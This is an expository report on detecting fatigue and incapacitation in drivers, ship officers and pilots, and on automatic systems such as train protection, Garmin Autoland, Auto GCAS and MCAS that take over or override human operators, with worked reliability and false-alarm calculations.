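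A case similar to *NCL Salten* occurred in October 2024, when the chief officer of the cargo ship *Kairit* fell asleep alone on the bridge after sending a seaman on a safety round. The captain arrived to find the ship 1.5 nautical miles off course and heading for the Danish coast. MSIU's *MV Kairit Final Safety Investigation Report* (2025), by Malta's marine investigators, records that the bridge alarm was off. Other alarms were ringing but had not woken the officer, which is a good reason for a bridge alarm to summon a second person. After a 2021 grounding in Scotland, British investigators called the disabling of bridge alarms endemic in the industry, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK MAIB* (2023).

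A key can stop a sleepy officer from silencing the alarm, but on *NCL Salten* it meant the alarm depended on one busy person remembering to turn it on. An alarm that came on automatically with the autopilot would avoid this problem.

### How camera monitoring works

A camera can look for signs of sleepiness or distraction without asking the operator to do anything. Designs differ, but most follow five steps:

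1. **Finding the eyes.** The camera films the driver's face, often in infrared light so that it also works at night. Software finds the face in each frame and marks points along the eyelids, nose and mouth.
2. **Measuring eyelids and gaze.** The software divides the gap between the eyelids by the width of the eye, so that leaning towards the camera does not change the result. It estimates where the driver is looking from the angle of the head and the position of the pupils.
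3. **Combining frames over time.** A single frame cannot distinguish a blink from sleep. At 30 frames a second, one minute gives 1,800 frames. If the eyes are closed in 270 of them, eyelid closure for that minute is 15%, compared with about 5% for someone who blinks 15 times for a fifth of a second. The software also records the longest single closure and the time spent looking away from the road.
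4. **Applying a threshold.** The designer might set the system to warn the driver when closure exceeds 12% over a minute, or when the eyes stay shut for a second and a half.
5. **Escalating.** The first warning may be a chime, followed by a vibrating seat and a call from the control room. Some vehicles can then stop themselves.

Sunglasses, low sun or a glance down at the speedometer can cause errors in the first two steps. A more serious problem is that a driver can have open eyes without paying attention. The coach driver in the earlier example, who sat upright with open eyes but did not respond to the brake lights ahead, might pass all of these tests.

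Researchers try to narrow that gap by measuring more of the body. *Driver-Net* (Rezaei and Azarmi, 2025) combined three cameras that filmed the driver from the front, from the side and over the shoulder. Its software tracked the head, posture and hands, and classified the driver as ready or not ready to take over from an automated car. Its accuracy reached 95.8%. All the data came from a driving simulator at the University of Leeds, so the study did not test the system in low sun or on drivers finishing a week of night shifts.

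Regulators have acted before better evidence from the road is available. According to Rezaei and Azarmi, the European Union has required drowsiness warnings in new vehicles since 7 July 2024, and distraction warnings became compulsory on 7 July 2026. In the United States, the NTSB has recommended that federal agencies write a performance standard for driver monitoring and make the systems mandatory, according to its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. A performance standard matters because a poor camera would satisfy a rule that only requires a camera.

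The need to monitor drivers for impairment grows as cars require less steering by hand. A sensor in the steering wheel cannot check whether drivers are paying attention when they are allowed to take their hands off it. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which a Ford that was steering itself hit stationary vehicles at highway speed.

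### Evidence from Croydon's trams

Croydon's trams provide several years of evidence from ordinary service, which is rarer than laboratory evidence. In October 2017, 11 months after the Sandilands accident, London Trams fitted its fleet with Guardian, a camera system that detects closed eyes and inattention. It sounds an alarm and then vibrates the seat. Oliver Stewart of the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), Britain's rail regulator, reported the results in a letter to the accident investigators (Stewart (2020), in *RAIB Report*).

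Guardian recorded 382 fatigue events in the 11 months from April 2018 to February 2019 and 167 in the 10 months from April 2019 to January 2020, a 52% fall in the monthly rate. The letter also reports a 44% reduction in microsleeps and drowsiness, but this may be the share that remained, since 167 is 44% of 382. Emergency braking caused by driver error, the leading cause of passenger injuries on the network, fell by 52%.

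In the first period, 130 drivers had a single event in a shift and 13 had more than one. The tramway had 146 drivers when RAIB surveyed them after the accident, so fatigue seems to have affected most of the workforce and not only a few unfit people. The company used the data to redesign drivers' duties and to map where they tended to lose attention. The number of events fell after it introduced the new duties.

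These are the company's own figures, and there was no comparison group. Over the same period, the company improved its fatigue management and added other safety systems, including speed warnings in the cab. The results therefore support the whole programme more than the camera alone. The letter also reports that no safety incident had followed a Guardian alert, but serious accidents are too rare for this to prove much. The company estimated that a tram would overturn about once in 125 years.

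Even so, it is better evidence than a simulator score. The cameras found hundreds of events that the hand control could not have detected, and the company changed working conditions in response. ORR later reported that every British tram network had fitted equipment to control speed and detect inattention, or had set a date to do so.

### Missed cases and false alarms

Lowering the threshold for a warning catches more sleepy drivers but also interrupts more alert ones. Software that checks a driver once a minute makes 92,400 checks a year if the driver works 220 shifts with seven hours at the controls in each. The example assumes that the driver has three dangerous episodes of drowsiness in that time, about the rate at which Guardian first recorded events in Croydon. The accuracies in this table are invented.

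| Threshold | Episodes caught | Alert minutes wrongly flagged | False alarms per driver per year | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 1% | 924 | 1 in 325 |
| Medium | 85% | 0.1% | 92 | 1 in 37 |
| High | 60% | 0.01% | 9 | 1 in 6 |

Most alarms are false even at the high threshold, because a driver is awake for almost all of the 92,400 minutes. A system that is 95.8% accurate could wrongly flag 4.2% of alert minutes, which would give about 18 false alarms per shift, and drivers would soon ignore it or cover the camera.

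Requiring two flagged minutes in a row would cut the false alarms at the low threshold from 924 to about nine if the errors were independent, but often they are not, because low sun or a pair of glasses can cause the same error for an hour. Waiting for the second minute also delays the alarm. A tram at 80 km/h travels more than a kilometre in that minute, and a microsleep may last only a few seconds.

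The best threshold depends on what an alarm triggers. A needless chime is a nuisance, but needless hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor. That risk was one reason Croydon did not connect Guardian to the brakes. The company feared the system would mistake a careful driver watching something beside the track for an inattentive one. The camera also had no certified level of reliability, so the tram's manufacturers thought a combined system would be impossible to get approved.

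Croydon fitted automatic braking that responds to a tram's speed, rather than to the driver's alertness, at 13 dangerous places. On a curve with a 20 km/h limit, it acts above 25 km/h, about half the speed at which the Sandilands tram would have overturned. Excessive speed is much easier to detect than a sleeping driver, and it can be detected regardless of why the driver failed to brake. Elsewhere on the network, the tramway still relies on drivers to respond to warnings.

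### Detecting alcohol

A breath test measures alcohol concentration, which the company can compare with a fixed limit. The result is less open to dispute than camera evidence of the effects of impairment, such as drooping eyelids. The company can also test drivers before the journey, when refusing to let someone drive endangers nobody.

False alarms are also easier to manage because one test per shift means 220 tests a year instead of 92,400 judgements. If one test in 1,000 wrongly showed alcohol, a sober driver would get a false positive about once every four and a half years, and a second test could correct it within minutes.

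A breath test checks for one substance at one moment. It misses fatigue, most drugs and anything the operator drinks after departure, and a colleague may be able to take it for someone else. The officer on watch in the 2021 Scottish grounding was probably both drunk and asleep. A test at the start of the watch might have kept that officer off the bridge, while a working bridge alarm could have summoned help whatever the reason the officer stopped responding.

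### Monitoring pilots

In an airliner, each pilot is monitored mainly by the other. Proposals to leave one pilot alone during cruise would transfer that task to sensors. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) identifies adequate detection of incapacitation, including mental health problems, as one of the main challenges.

Hospitals already monitor heartbeat, breathing and brain activity, but Simons and colleagues found no algorithm that can reliably detect incapacitation in flight from these signals. Subtle incapacitation is harder to detect, because a pilot with impaired judgement may not notice the impairment or may deny it. Methods for detecting it from a pilot's behaviour remain experimental. Simons and colleagues therefore regard the second pilot as the main safeguard.

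That safeguard is also imperfect, as the slow reactions of crews in the simulator study by Harper, Kidera and Cullen suggest. A machine might be better at noticing closed eyes or a missing pulse, but a colleague can ask a question, judge whether the answer makes sense, and compare the pilot's behaviour with how they usually fly.

The reliability requirement is also much stricter than on the road. For an airline to meet its safety target, the backup for a lone pilot in cruise can fail in only about 1 in 1,750 incapacitations. A sensor that missed 4.2% of incapacitations, or about 1 in 24, would far exceed that limit even if the systems that respond to it never failed.

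False alarms would be a problem too. Under the proposals, one pilot would be alone at the controls for up to two and a half hours at a time. With one judgement a minute and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about one in seven of the longest periods would include a false alarm, and each alarm could wake the pilot who is meant to be resting. For a pilot at the limit of the 1% rule, there would be about 50,000 false alarms for every real collapse. If subtle incapacitation is as common as flight crews reported in the European survey, about twice in 1,000 hours, there would be about 30 false alarms for every real case, but those cases are the hardest to detect with sensors.

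Neither sensors nor breath tests would have revealed what the Germanwings co-pilot intended. He was awake and operating the controls normally, so a system designed to detect sleep or collapse would probably have classified him as fit to fly.

### When monitoring is justified

A camera that films someone's face throughout the working day is a serious intrusion, and an employer should be able to show that it makes passengers safer. For trams, the Croydon figures are a reasonable start. A stronger test would be to fit the cameras at some depots before others and compare accidents and hard braking, as well as the number of alerts. The results should include false alarms, because drivers have to deal with them.

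The amount of data the system needs depends on its purpose. To wake a driver, the software can analyse each image inside the vehicle and delete it at once. To improve rosters, a company needs the time and place of each event but rarely the driver's name. Investigating a crash may require video, which is why RAIB recommended after the Sandilands accident that tramways consider cameras in the cab. A recorder that overwrites its footage every few days, and that a manager can open only after an accident, would serve that purpose without giving the company a permanent video record of every driver.

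Croydon's system warns the driver in the cab and also alerts the company almost immediately, through a data centre in Arizona. Managers can see which drivers have repeated events, and a supervisor can arrange relief for a driver who has just fallen asleep before the next trip begins. The alerts also create a record that the company could use in a disciplinary case.

Some Croydon tram drivers told RAIB that, before the accident, they had braked hard or used the emergency brake to slow down for the Sandilands curve. None had reported it, mainly because of some managers' attitudes and fear of being disciplined. Nine days before the accident, another tram had taken the curve at more than 45 km/h and probably come close to tipping over. Managers did not know how often drivers were braking late there, so they did nothing about it.

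A camera can reveal some of what drivers are afraid to report. But if the company punishes drivers for what the camera records, they may hide more, as pilots do when they fear losing their certificates, or interfere with the equipment, as Sydney's drivers did with their flag sticks.

Drivers also object that they can be disciplined for tiredness their employer helped to cause. RAIB found that Croydon's rosters and use of rest-day working did not always follow good industry practice, although it did not consider this a cause of the accident. The reply is that monitoring can reveal bad rosters as well as tired drivers. Croydon's redesign of its duties supports this, but it depended on the company choosing to use the data that way.

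An alarm is also weak evidence against an individual driver. At the medium threshold in the table, 146 drivers would generate about 13,500 false alarms a year and fewer than 400 real ones. Someone could review video of each event and remove most of the errors, but this would make the monitoring more intrusive, because a stranger would be watching the drivers' faces.

Giving drivers complete immunity from consequences would go too far. The driver in the 2019 Manchester incident had been in similar incidents before, and RAIB found that the company had not dealt with them adequately. Under a fair rule, a driver might get rest and a medical check after a first fatigue event, and move to other work after several until doctors find the cause. The company could then limit discipline to conduct the driver controls, such as covering the camera or hiding a second job that leaves no time for sleep.

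Individual consent cannot settle these questions, because a driver who may lose the job for refusing is not free to refuse. Collective bargaining gives the workforce more power to set conditions. A union could ask for a trial period, a list of who may see the data, a deletion date and a ban on using the data to measure productivity. It could also require the company to change a roster that produces too many alerts. Agreeing could benefit the company too, since drivers who trust the system are less likely to disable it. But passengers are not represented in these negotiations, so a regulator should still decide how well the system must detect a sleeping driver.

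## Designing automation that takes over when the operator fails

An alarm can wake a driver who has dozed off, but if the driver's heart has stopped and nobody else can reach the controls, a machine has to take over. Trains, cars, small aircraft and fighter jets already have systems that do this. These systems differ mostly in what triggers them, how quickly they act and whether a conscious operator can cancel them.

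### How an automatic rescue works

Every automatic rescue follows the same sequence. Something triggers the system, which warns the operator so that a healthy one can respond. If no response comes, the system takes control, brings the vehicle to a safe end state and at some point returns control to a person.

Designers can make automation take over in response to the operator's condition or to danger to the vehicle. A system that detects closed eyes or idle controls can act long before a crash, but a healthy operator will sometimes trigger it. One that detects excessive speed or rising ground, such as the speed-triggered braking on Croydon's trams, acts later and only against dangers its designers foresaw, but it works whatever has happened to the operator.

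Transferring control is difficult because a slumped driver can still press on the controls. The system has to ignore an unconscious driver's foot on the accelerator but hand control to a conscious driver who steers around an obstacle. Returning control too early can put the vehicle back in danger, because a person who comes round after a seizure may be confused for several minutes.

The safe end state depends on the vehicle. A stopped train is usually safe because signals keep other trains away. A car stopped in a motorway lane is not, and an aircraft is safe only once it has stopped on a runway.

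### A time budget for a car

Suppose a driver loses consciousness at 100 km/h, or about 28 metres a second. A camera needs three seconds of closed eyes to detect the problem, an alarm then sounds for five seconds, and the brakes take half a second to build pressure. The car then slows at 4 metres per second squared, the minimum that *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012) counts as emergency braking. The table compares this car with one that has only a steering-wheel sensor and waits much longer before it acts. Apart from the braking rate, the inputs are assumptions.

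| Stage | Camera | Steering-wheel sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 s, 83 m | 15 s, 417 m |
| Warning | 5 s, 139 m | 15 s, 417 m |
| Brakes build up pressure | 0.5 s, 14 m | 0.5 s, 14 m |
| Braking to a halt | 6.9 s, 96 m | 6.9 s, 96 m |
| Total | about 15 s, 330 m | about 37 s, 940 m |

If stationary traffic were 500 metres ahead, the car with the camera would stop 170 metres short of it. The other car would reach the traffic at full speed while its alarm was still sounding, unless a separate collision-avoidance system braked first.

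Most of the distance comes before braking begins. Braking twice as hard would shorten the first car's distance by 48 metres, while cutting two seconds from the warning would shorten it by 56. But a shorter warning gives a healthy driver less time to cancel a false alarm.

Automation has even less time to correct steering than to brake. Like the coach in the earlier example, a car that veers by one degree can leave its lane after one second, before any camera has detected a problem. So an emergency stop that starts eight seconds later helps only if the car was already keeping itself in its lane.

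### Trains that enforce signals and speed limits

Automatic train protection applies the brakes when a train is going too fast or is about to pass a stop signal. In the European Train Control System, beacons between the rails or a radio link transmit how far the train may go and how fast. For every point ahead, an onboard computer calculates the highest speed from which the train could still slow down in time. It warns the driver as the train nears that speed and brakes if the train exceeds it.

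At a typical braking rate of 0.7 metres per second squared, the train that overturned at Waterfall would have needed about 560 metres to slow from 117 km/h to the curve's limit of 60 km/h. A protection system whose data included the curve would have started braking at least that far before it, without needing to detect that the driver had collapsed.

The system can prevent only the accidents it has data for, and it has no data on a broken rail or a lorry stuck on a level crossing. It also cannot improve grip on slippery rails. In 2021 a train near Salisbury, in England, slid past a red signal and hit another train although the driver had applied the emergency brake.

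Gaps in the coverage of automatic train protection have been deadlier. In 2013 a Spanish express entered an 80 km/h curve near Santiago de Compostela at about 179 km/h, shortly after the driver took a phone call, and 79 people died. The European train control system ended before the curve, and the train was running without it. In 2016 a commuter train ran into the end of the track at Hoboken, New Jersey, killing a woman on the platform. The engineer had undiagnosed sleep apnoea, and the American system, positive train control, did not cover the station's terminal tracks.

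The US Congress required positive train control in 2008, after an engineer who had been texting passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and 25 people died. Railways finished installing it at the end of 2020. By then the NTSB had counted about 150 accidents since 1969, with some 300 deaths, that the system could have prevented. That figure is an estimate of what the system might have prevented, because a train that brakes in time is seldom investigated. Still, the case that train protection works is stronger than the case for any system that must first detect that the operator has failed.

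### Cars that stop for an unresponsive driver

Cars have two kinds of automatic stop for a driver who does not respond. One is for cars with conditional automation, which are already driving themselves when they issue a takeover request. The UN regulation for these cars originally limited them to 60 km/h and now allows up to 130 km/h. If the driver does not respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre, in which it switches on the hazard lights and brakes at no more than 4 m/s². From 130 km/h, the wait and the stop together take about 520 metres. The delay is tolerable because the car continues to steer and keep its distance.

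In a car that the driver steers, or one with partial automation, the machine has to take on more of the driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *Description of Risk Mitigation Function (RMF)*, a document from UN negotiations on car rules, defines an emergency function that, if the driver becomes unresponsive, steers for a limited time and brings the car to a safe stop. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's vehicle forum adopted it in 2021 with seven votes in favour, none against and 27 abstentions.

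The hardest design question is where the vehicle should stop. Japan's transport ministry has written separate design guides for vehicles that stop in their lane and for those that pull over, both listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 79*. Stopping in the lane is simpler, but it leaves an unconscious driver in the path of traffic. Pulling over requires the car to find a gap, cross other lanes and recognise a hard shoulder, if there is one. On a fast, busy road, a car that cannot change lanes safely may do better to slow gradually with its hazard lights on than to stop abruptly.

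These systems also depend on the car detecting what is ahead. A car that fails to detect a stationary vehicle while a driver is supervising it, as the Fords in San Antonio and Philadelphia did, may also fail to detect one while the driver is unconscious.

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, now tests how cars intervene when a driver is unresponsive. Track tests can confirm that a car stops when its driver is motionless, but they cannot measure how many crashes this prevents. Estimating that would require comparing crashes in cars with and without the function. Because drivers rarely collapse suddenly at the wheel, the comparison would need a very large number of cars.

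### Small aircraft that land themselves

Autoland, made by the American electronics company Garmin, is an emergency landing system for small aircraft that anyone on board can start with a button. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a notice to British pilots and controllers, the system can also start by itself if the pilot has not touched the controls for some time, if the aircraft has been flying erratically, or if the cabin loses pressure. After a loss of pressure, the aircraft first descends, by default to 15,000 feet, where the pilot is more likely to regain consciousness.

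Before taking control, the system allows up to ten seconds to cancel if someone pressed the button, and two minutes if it activated automatically. It then broadcasts a distress call and usually flies straight and level for 25 seconds. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* explains that this gives controllers time to move other aircraft out of the way. Meanwhile, the system looks for an airport within 200 nautical miles, taking into account weather, wind, fuel and runway length. It flies a satellite-guided approach, uses a radio altimeter to time the touchdown, brakes to a stop on the runway and, in some aircraft, shuts down the engines.

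The two-minute delay makes the automatic trigger less useful near the ground. An aircraft on a normal approach descends at about 700 feet a minute, so it loses about 1,400 feet in that time. If a lone pilot collapsed below that height, the aircraft would probably hit the ground before the system took over, unless a passenger pressed the button.

Autoland cannot detect other aircraft or follow a controller's instructions. It will not abandon a landing if something is blocking the runway, and older versions may choose a closed runway. If the aircraft loses its satellite signal, it flies straight until the signal returns. Franklin (2021), in *Emergency Autoland*, an article for Europe's aviation regulator, adds that mechanical faults, a lack of fuel, or a person's hands or feet on the controls can defeat the system. A pilot who collapses onto the rudder pedals could therefore prevent Autoland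 from working.

The first emergency use of Garmin Autoland came on 20 December 2025, and neither pilot was incapacitated. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) describes the flight. A twin-engine King Air had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure and the pilots put on their oxygen masks. The emergency systems engaged automatically, selected an airport near Denver and landed the aircraft safely.

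During the flight, the automatic voice announced "pilot incapacitation" on the radio. The company that operated the aircraft later said this was wrong, and that the pilots were monitoring the system and ready to take over, but left it engaged because of icing, cloud, mountains and the unexplained loss of pressure. The company also mentioned the system's "binary (all-or-nothing) function", which meant the pilots could not use part of it and do the rest of the flying themselves. Another pilot in the area heard one of the crew on the emergency frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask. This supports the company's account that at least one of them was conscious.

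The flight is therefore good evidence that Autoland can find an airport and land in difficult conditions, but not that it can detect an incapacitated pilot. It treated a deliberate decision not to intervene as incapacitation and reported this to controllers, who cleared other traffic away. The mistake did little harm here, but it could matter more if controllers came to expect such calls to be false.

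By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had the system, and this was still its only recorded emergency activation (Daleo, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, 2026). One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. Garmin's test landings suggest a far higher rate, but a backup for a lone airline pilot would have to fail in no more than about 1 in 1,170 incapacitations, and one landing is almost no evidence that the system meets that standard. Many aircraft still lack the system. In 2024, a passenger had to land a different model of King Air after the pilot had a fatal cardiac arrest (AIN, *NTSB*, 2026).

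### Fighter jets that pull up

In a hard turn, blood drains from a fighter pilot's head, and the pilot can lose consciousness within seconds. A working aircraft may then dive into the ground. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control just before it is too late for the jet to pull up.

The system continually compares the jet's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a 2009 presentation by Skoog, NASA's project manager, describes the three phases of the recovery the system predicts: a short delay, a roll to wings level with a pull-up at five times the force of gravity, and a climb. If that recovery would only just clear the ground, the system carries it out and then returns control to the pilot.

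Earlier systems only sounded a warning. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that false alarms made pilots distrust those warnings, that disoriented pilots could respond wrongly, and that unconscious pilots could not respond. But taking control automatically is also risky, because an unnecessary pull-up in combat could get a pilot killed. The designers therefore set three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid a collision. Because avoiding a collision ranks last, the system may do nothing if its data appear unreliable.

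To find out when an automatic pull-up would annoy pilots, the developers had them fly towards terrain and recover manually when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The "nuisance budget" is the time between this comfort limit and the last moment when the jet could recover. The system can act within that time without interrupting a pilot who has the situation under control. Time worked better than height because a jet in a steep dive needs far more room to recover than one in level flight.

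Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, in the US Air Force's magazine, describes a student pilot who passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. The jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet while the instructor, in another aircraft, repeatedly called on the student to recover. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) then rolled the jet upright and pulled it out of the dive. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the jet's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably because it counted at a different date.

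This is the strongest record of any system that takes control from an incapacitated pilot. Shapiro also reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups in tests without a failure. If the tests resembled real emergencies, we can be 95% confident that the system fails less than once in about 560 attempts.

The system suits fighters partly because pilots who black out in a turn usually wake within half a minute. It can raise the nose but cannot land, so if a pilot has had a stroke, the jet may be safe for the next few minutes and still crash when it runs out of fuel. Pilots can also switch the system off. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust it too much may fly more aggressively.

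Adapting the idea to other aircraft is difficult. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, tested a NASA version for light aircraft. It prevented 98.5% of collisions in more than 60,000 simulated situations. But when they checked it against recordings of more than 8,000 real flights, it would have intervened unnecessarily in over 30% of them, especially near airports. Pilots would switch off a system that interrupted them that often. Light aircraft fly towards the ground every time they land, so the system needs to recognise runways as well as mountains.

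### Who should have the last word

A healthy operator can override or switch off each of these systems, though on a train this may require breaking a seal or calling the signaller. In an aircraft with Autoland, the pilot only has to press the autopilot's disconnect button. This override protects the aircraft if the automation is wrong, but not against a deliberate crash like that of Germanwings flight 9525, whose co-pilot could have cancelled such a system each time it activated.

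The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when automation is wrong and hard to stop. Boeing's MCAS software pushed the nose down if the aircraft seemed to be flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, the sensor MCAS was using on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

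Pilots could stop MCAS by cutting power to the motor it used, but Boeing had not told them about the software before the first crash. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did know, and they cut the power when the same fault occurred in March 2019. At their speed, the force of the air made the manual wheel almost impossible to turn. They restored the power, MCAS acted again, and 157 people died. An off switch needs to leave the operator able to fly the aircraft.

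Boeing's revised software compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and cannot push harder than the pilots can pull. A hypothetical calculation shows how much the comparison helps. If a sensor gives a dangerously wrong reading once in 100,000 hours, a fleet that flies three million hours a year will get 30 such readings a year from any one sensor position. The chance that two independent sensors fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, or about once in 3,000 years for that fleet.

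When two sensors disagree, an automated system can detect the fault and stop, but it can't determine which sensor is right. A rescue system that must keep flying needs at least three sensors so that it can reject one that disagrees with the other two. This method can still fail if the same problem affects two sensors at once. In November 2014, two of the three angle sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at the same position after take-off from Bilbao. The flight computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct, and a protection meant to prevent an accident put the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet, and the pilots regained normal control by switching off part of the system. If they had been unable to do so, the protection might have caused an accident.

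Conflicts also arise when nobody has settled which instruction to follow. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were on course to collide near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Only one controller was working in the Zurich control room while his colleague rested, and he noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the two aircraft's collision-avoidance systems issued coordinated instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed the system, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

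The crews would probably have avoided the collision if both had obeyed the same source, either the controller or the collision-avoidance system. The controller did not know what instructions the system had given, and the rules available to the Tupolev's crew were ambiguous about which source took precedence. International rules now clearly require pilots to follow the system, even against a controller's instructions. The system is the better choice in the last half-minute because the two aircraft exchange data directly, while a controller's information is several seconds old.

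Autoland does not fit this arrangement because it does not respond to orders from the collision-avoidance system. The Civil Aviation Authority warns that the other aircraft's system may therefore have to reverse its own order. Autoland relies on other aircraft keeping clear after its distress call. That is reasonable for a rare emergency in a small aircraft, but it would be weak protection for airliners in crowded airspace.

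### Autopilots that nobody on board can override

In 2006 Boeing obtained a patent on an "uninterruptible" autopilot meant to defeat hijackers. Once activated, it would fly the aircraft to a safe airport, by itself or under direction from the ground, and nobody on board could regain control. After the Germanwings crash, the head of Germany's air traffic control company suggested developing technology to take over an airliner from the ground. The Germanwings aircraft descended for about ten minutes, so a ground team might have had time to act.

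How reliable such a system must be depends on how often pilots crash airliners deliberately. The BEA's list of cases since 1980 includes seven fatal ones, or eight with Germanwings, which suggests roughly one deliberate crash per 100 million airline flights, or one per 200 million hours at two hours a flight. A system that prevented all of these crashes would still destroy more aircraft than it saved if its own errors caused crashes more often than that. American design guidance for airliners sets a stricter limit of about one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A system that met it would, on paper, prevent five crashes for each one it caused.

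The 737 MAX is a reason not to rely on that figure. Regulators had approved MCAS, and it caused two crashes within 22 months of the aircraft entering airline service. Testing cannot confirm the figure either, because demonstrating one failure per billion hours with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 40 years of flying by all the world's airlines. The estimate has to come from engineering analysis, which can miss the same things the designers missed.

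Such a system would also have to keep working when a pilot tried to disable it, so its power supply would have to be out of the crew's reach. But crews sometimes need to cut the power to burning equipment. Fireproof compartments and automatic fuses can reduce this conflict, but cannot remove it while the crew has no way to cut the power.

Control from the ground also requires someone to judge when to intervene. A silent aircraft in a rapid descent may have a suicidal pilot, but it may also have lost cabin pressure, with a crew too busy to answer. The King Air near Denver in December 2025 looked to controllers like an aircraft with incapacitated pilots. Taking control from a competent crew during such an emergency could cause a crash.

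The security risk is greater still. A pilot who means harm can crash one aircraft, but someone who broke into a ground-control network, or who worked there, might be able to reach many at once. Encryption and requiring two people to approve each command would make this harder, as would a link that could only start an automatic landing at a listed airport. An attacker could still jam such a link or trigger a needless landing, but would have much less power to cause a crash. Deliberate crashes by pilots are very rare, so full remote control offers too little benefit to justify creating a new way to attack a whole fleet.

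A system with less authority is easier to defend. Ground-collision avoidance on an airliner could pull the aircraft up for a few seconds, during which the pilots could not cancel it, and then return control to them. This might have stopped the Germanwings descent, or at least prolonged the flight while the captain tried to get through the cockpit door. In 2018 a test pilot who had worked on the fighter system predicted that airliners would have it before long, but Aviation Today (2018) reported that Boeing and Airbus had no near-term plans for it.

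Designers normally allow for a pull-up of 2.5 g in an airliner, half of what Auto GCAS uses in a fighter, so an airliner system would have to act earlier and could interrupt a healthy crew more often. It would also have to permit landings, which leaves a gap in protection close to the runway. In 1982, the Japan Airlines captain pushed the controls forward 164 feet above the ground, where even a perfect system would have had almost no room to recover.

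## Deciding whether one operator is enough

An automatic landing system does one part of a second pilot's job, landing the aircraft after a colleague collapses. The second pilot also catches mistakes, shares the work, notices illness and makes a deliberate crash harder. A company that wants to use only one operator has to show who or what will do each of these things instead.

### What a second person does

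The table shows how far a machine or another person could do a second airline pilot's work.

| Job | Machine | Cabin crew member | Person on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking decisions and actions | Can check predictable tasks, but not every decision | Lacks the training | Can discuss a plan, but knows less about the situation on board |
| Sharing the work | Can fly, avoid other aircraft and prompt the steps of a procedure | Looks after passengers, as now | Can look up weather and suggest airports |
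| Noticing incapacitation | Sensors still miss subtle cases | Can look in from time to time | May notice when the pilot stops answering |
| Taking over | Some small aircraft can land themselves | Needs flying skills and regular practice | Needs a secure and reliable control link |
| Preventing deliberate harm | Works only if the pilot cannot switch it off | Can open the door or call for help | Could take control, but the link gives attackers a way in |

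Checking is the hardest of these jobs to replace. When one pilot sets a new altitude, the other confirms it, and before diverting they compare airports, weather and fuel together. A computer can catch a landing distance longer than the runway because a programmer can write that rule in advance. It helps much less when a pilot has to weigh a passenger's worsening illness against bad weather at the nearest airport. Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that makes up for the missing cross-check.

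Cabin crew can look in on a lone pilot, and European guidance already suggests such checks when one pilot naps. If they check every 15 minutes, a pilot who collapses at a random moment will go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew. In their report on single-pilot operations, Rutten and colleagues also consider having a flight attendant, commuting pilot or air marshal on board who could help land the aircraft. That person would have to be on every flight and stay in practice, which would use up some of the savings.

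If a ground operator assisted one flight from start to finish, the airline would still need two people per flight, and they would find it harder to communicate than two pilots in a cockpit. The airline saves on staff only if each ground operator watches several flights. Suppose an operator watches ten, and each needs the operator's full attention for an hour once in every 500 hours of flying. When one pilot calls for help, the chance that at least one of the other nine will also call within the hour is about 2%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the problems are unrelated. A storm or a closed airport could make all ten pilots call at once.

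A second person also doesn't help if they are absent, like the seaman who had left the *Kairit*'s bridge, or untrained and reluctant to speak up, like some guards on Sydney's trains.

### The European study of flying the cruise alone

After aircraft manufacturers approached EASA about extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), the agency commissioned research into whether one pilot could fly the cruise as safely as two. The researchers compared how one pilot and two pilots would handle each event in a flight, from radio calls to fires. They drew on earlier studies, interviews with industry, a survey and two simulator trials.

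In the version they examined, the resting pilot is away for up to 150 minutes, including the time needed to wake up, recover and hear a briefing. The autopilot stays on throughout. The rest ends early if the lone pilot has too much to do or has to make a difficult decision.

About 6,300 people answered the survey, and 4,161 of them gave information about incapacitation or impairment. They mentioned fatigue most often, and many had fallen asleep on duty or seen a colleague do so. These answers support keeping two pilots, because a tired pilot needs an alert colleague, but they also show that the colleague is not always alert. Pilots with strong views on crew size may have been more likely to respond.

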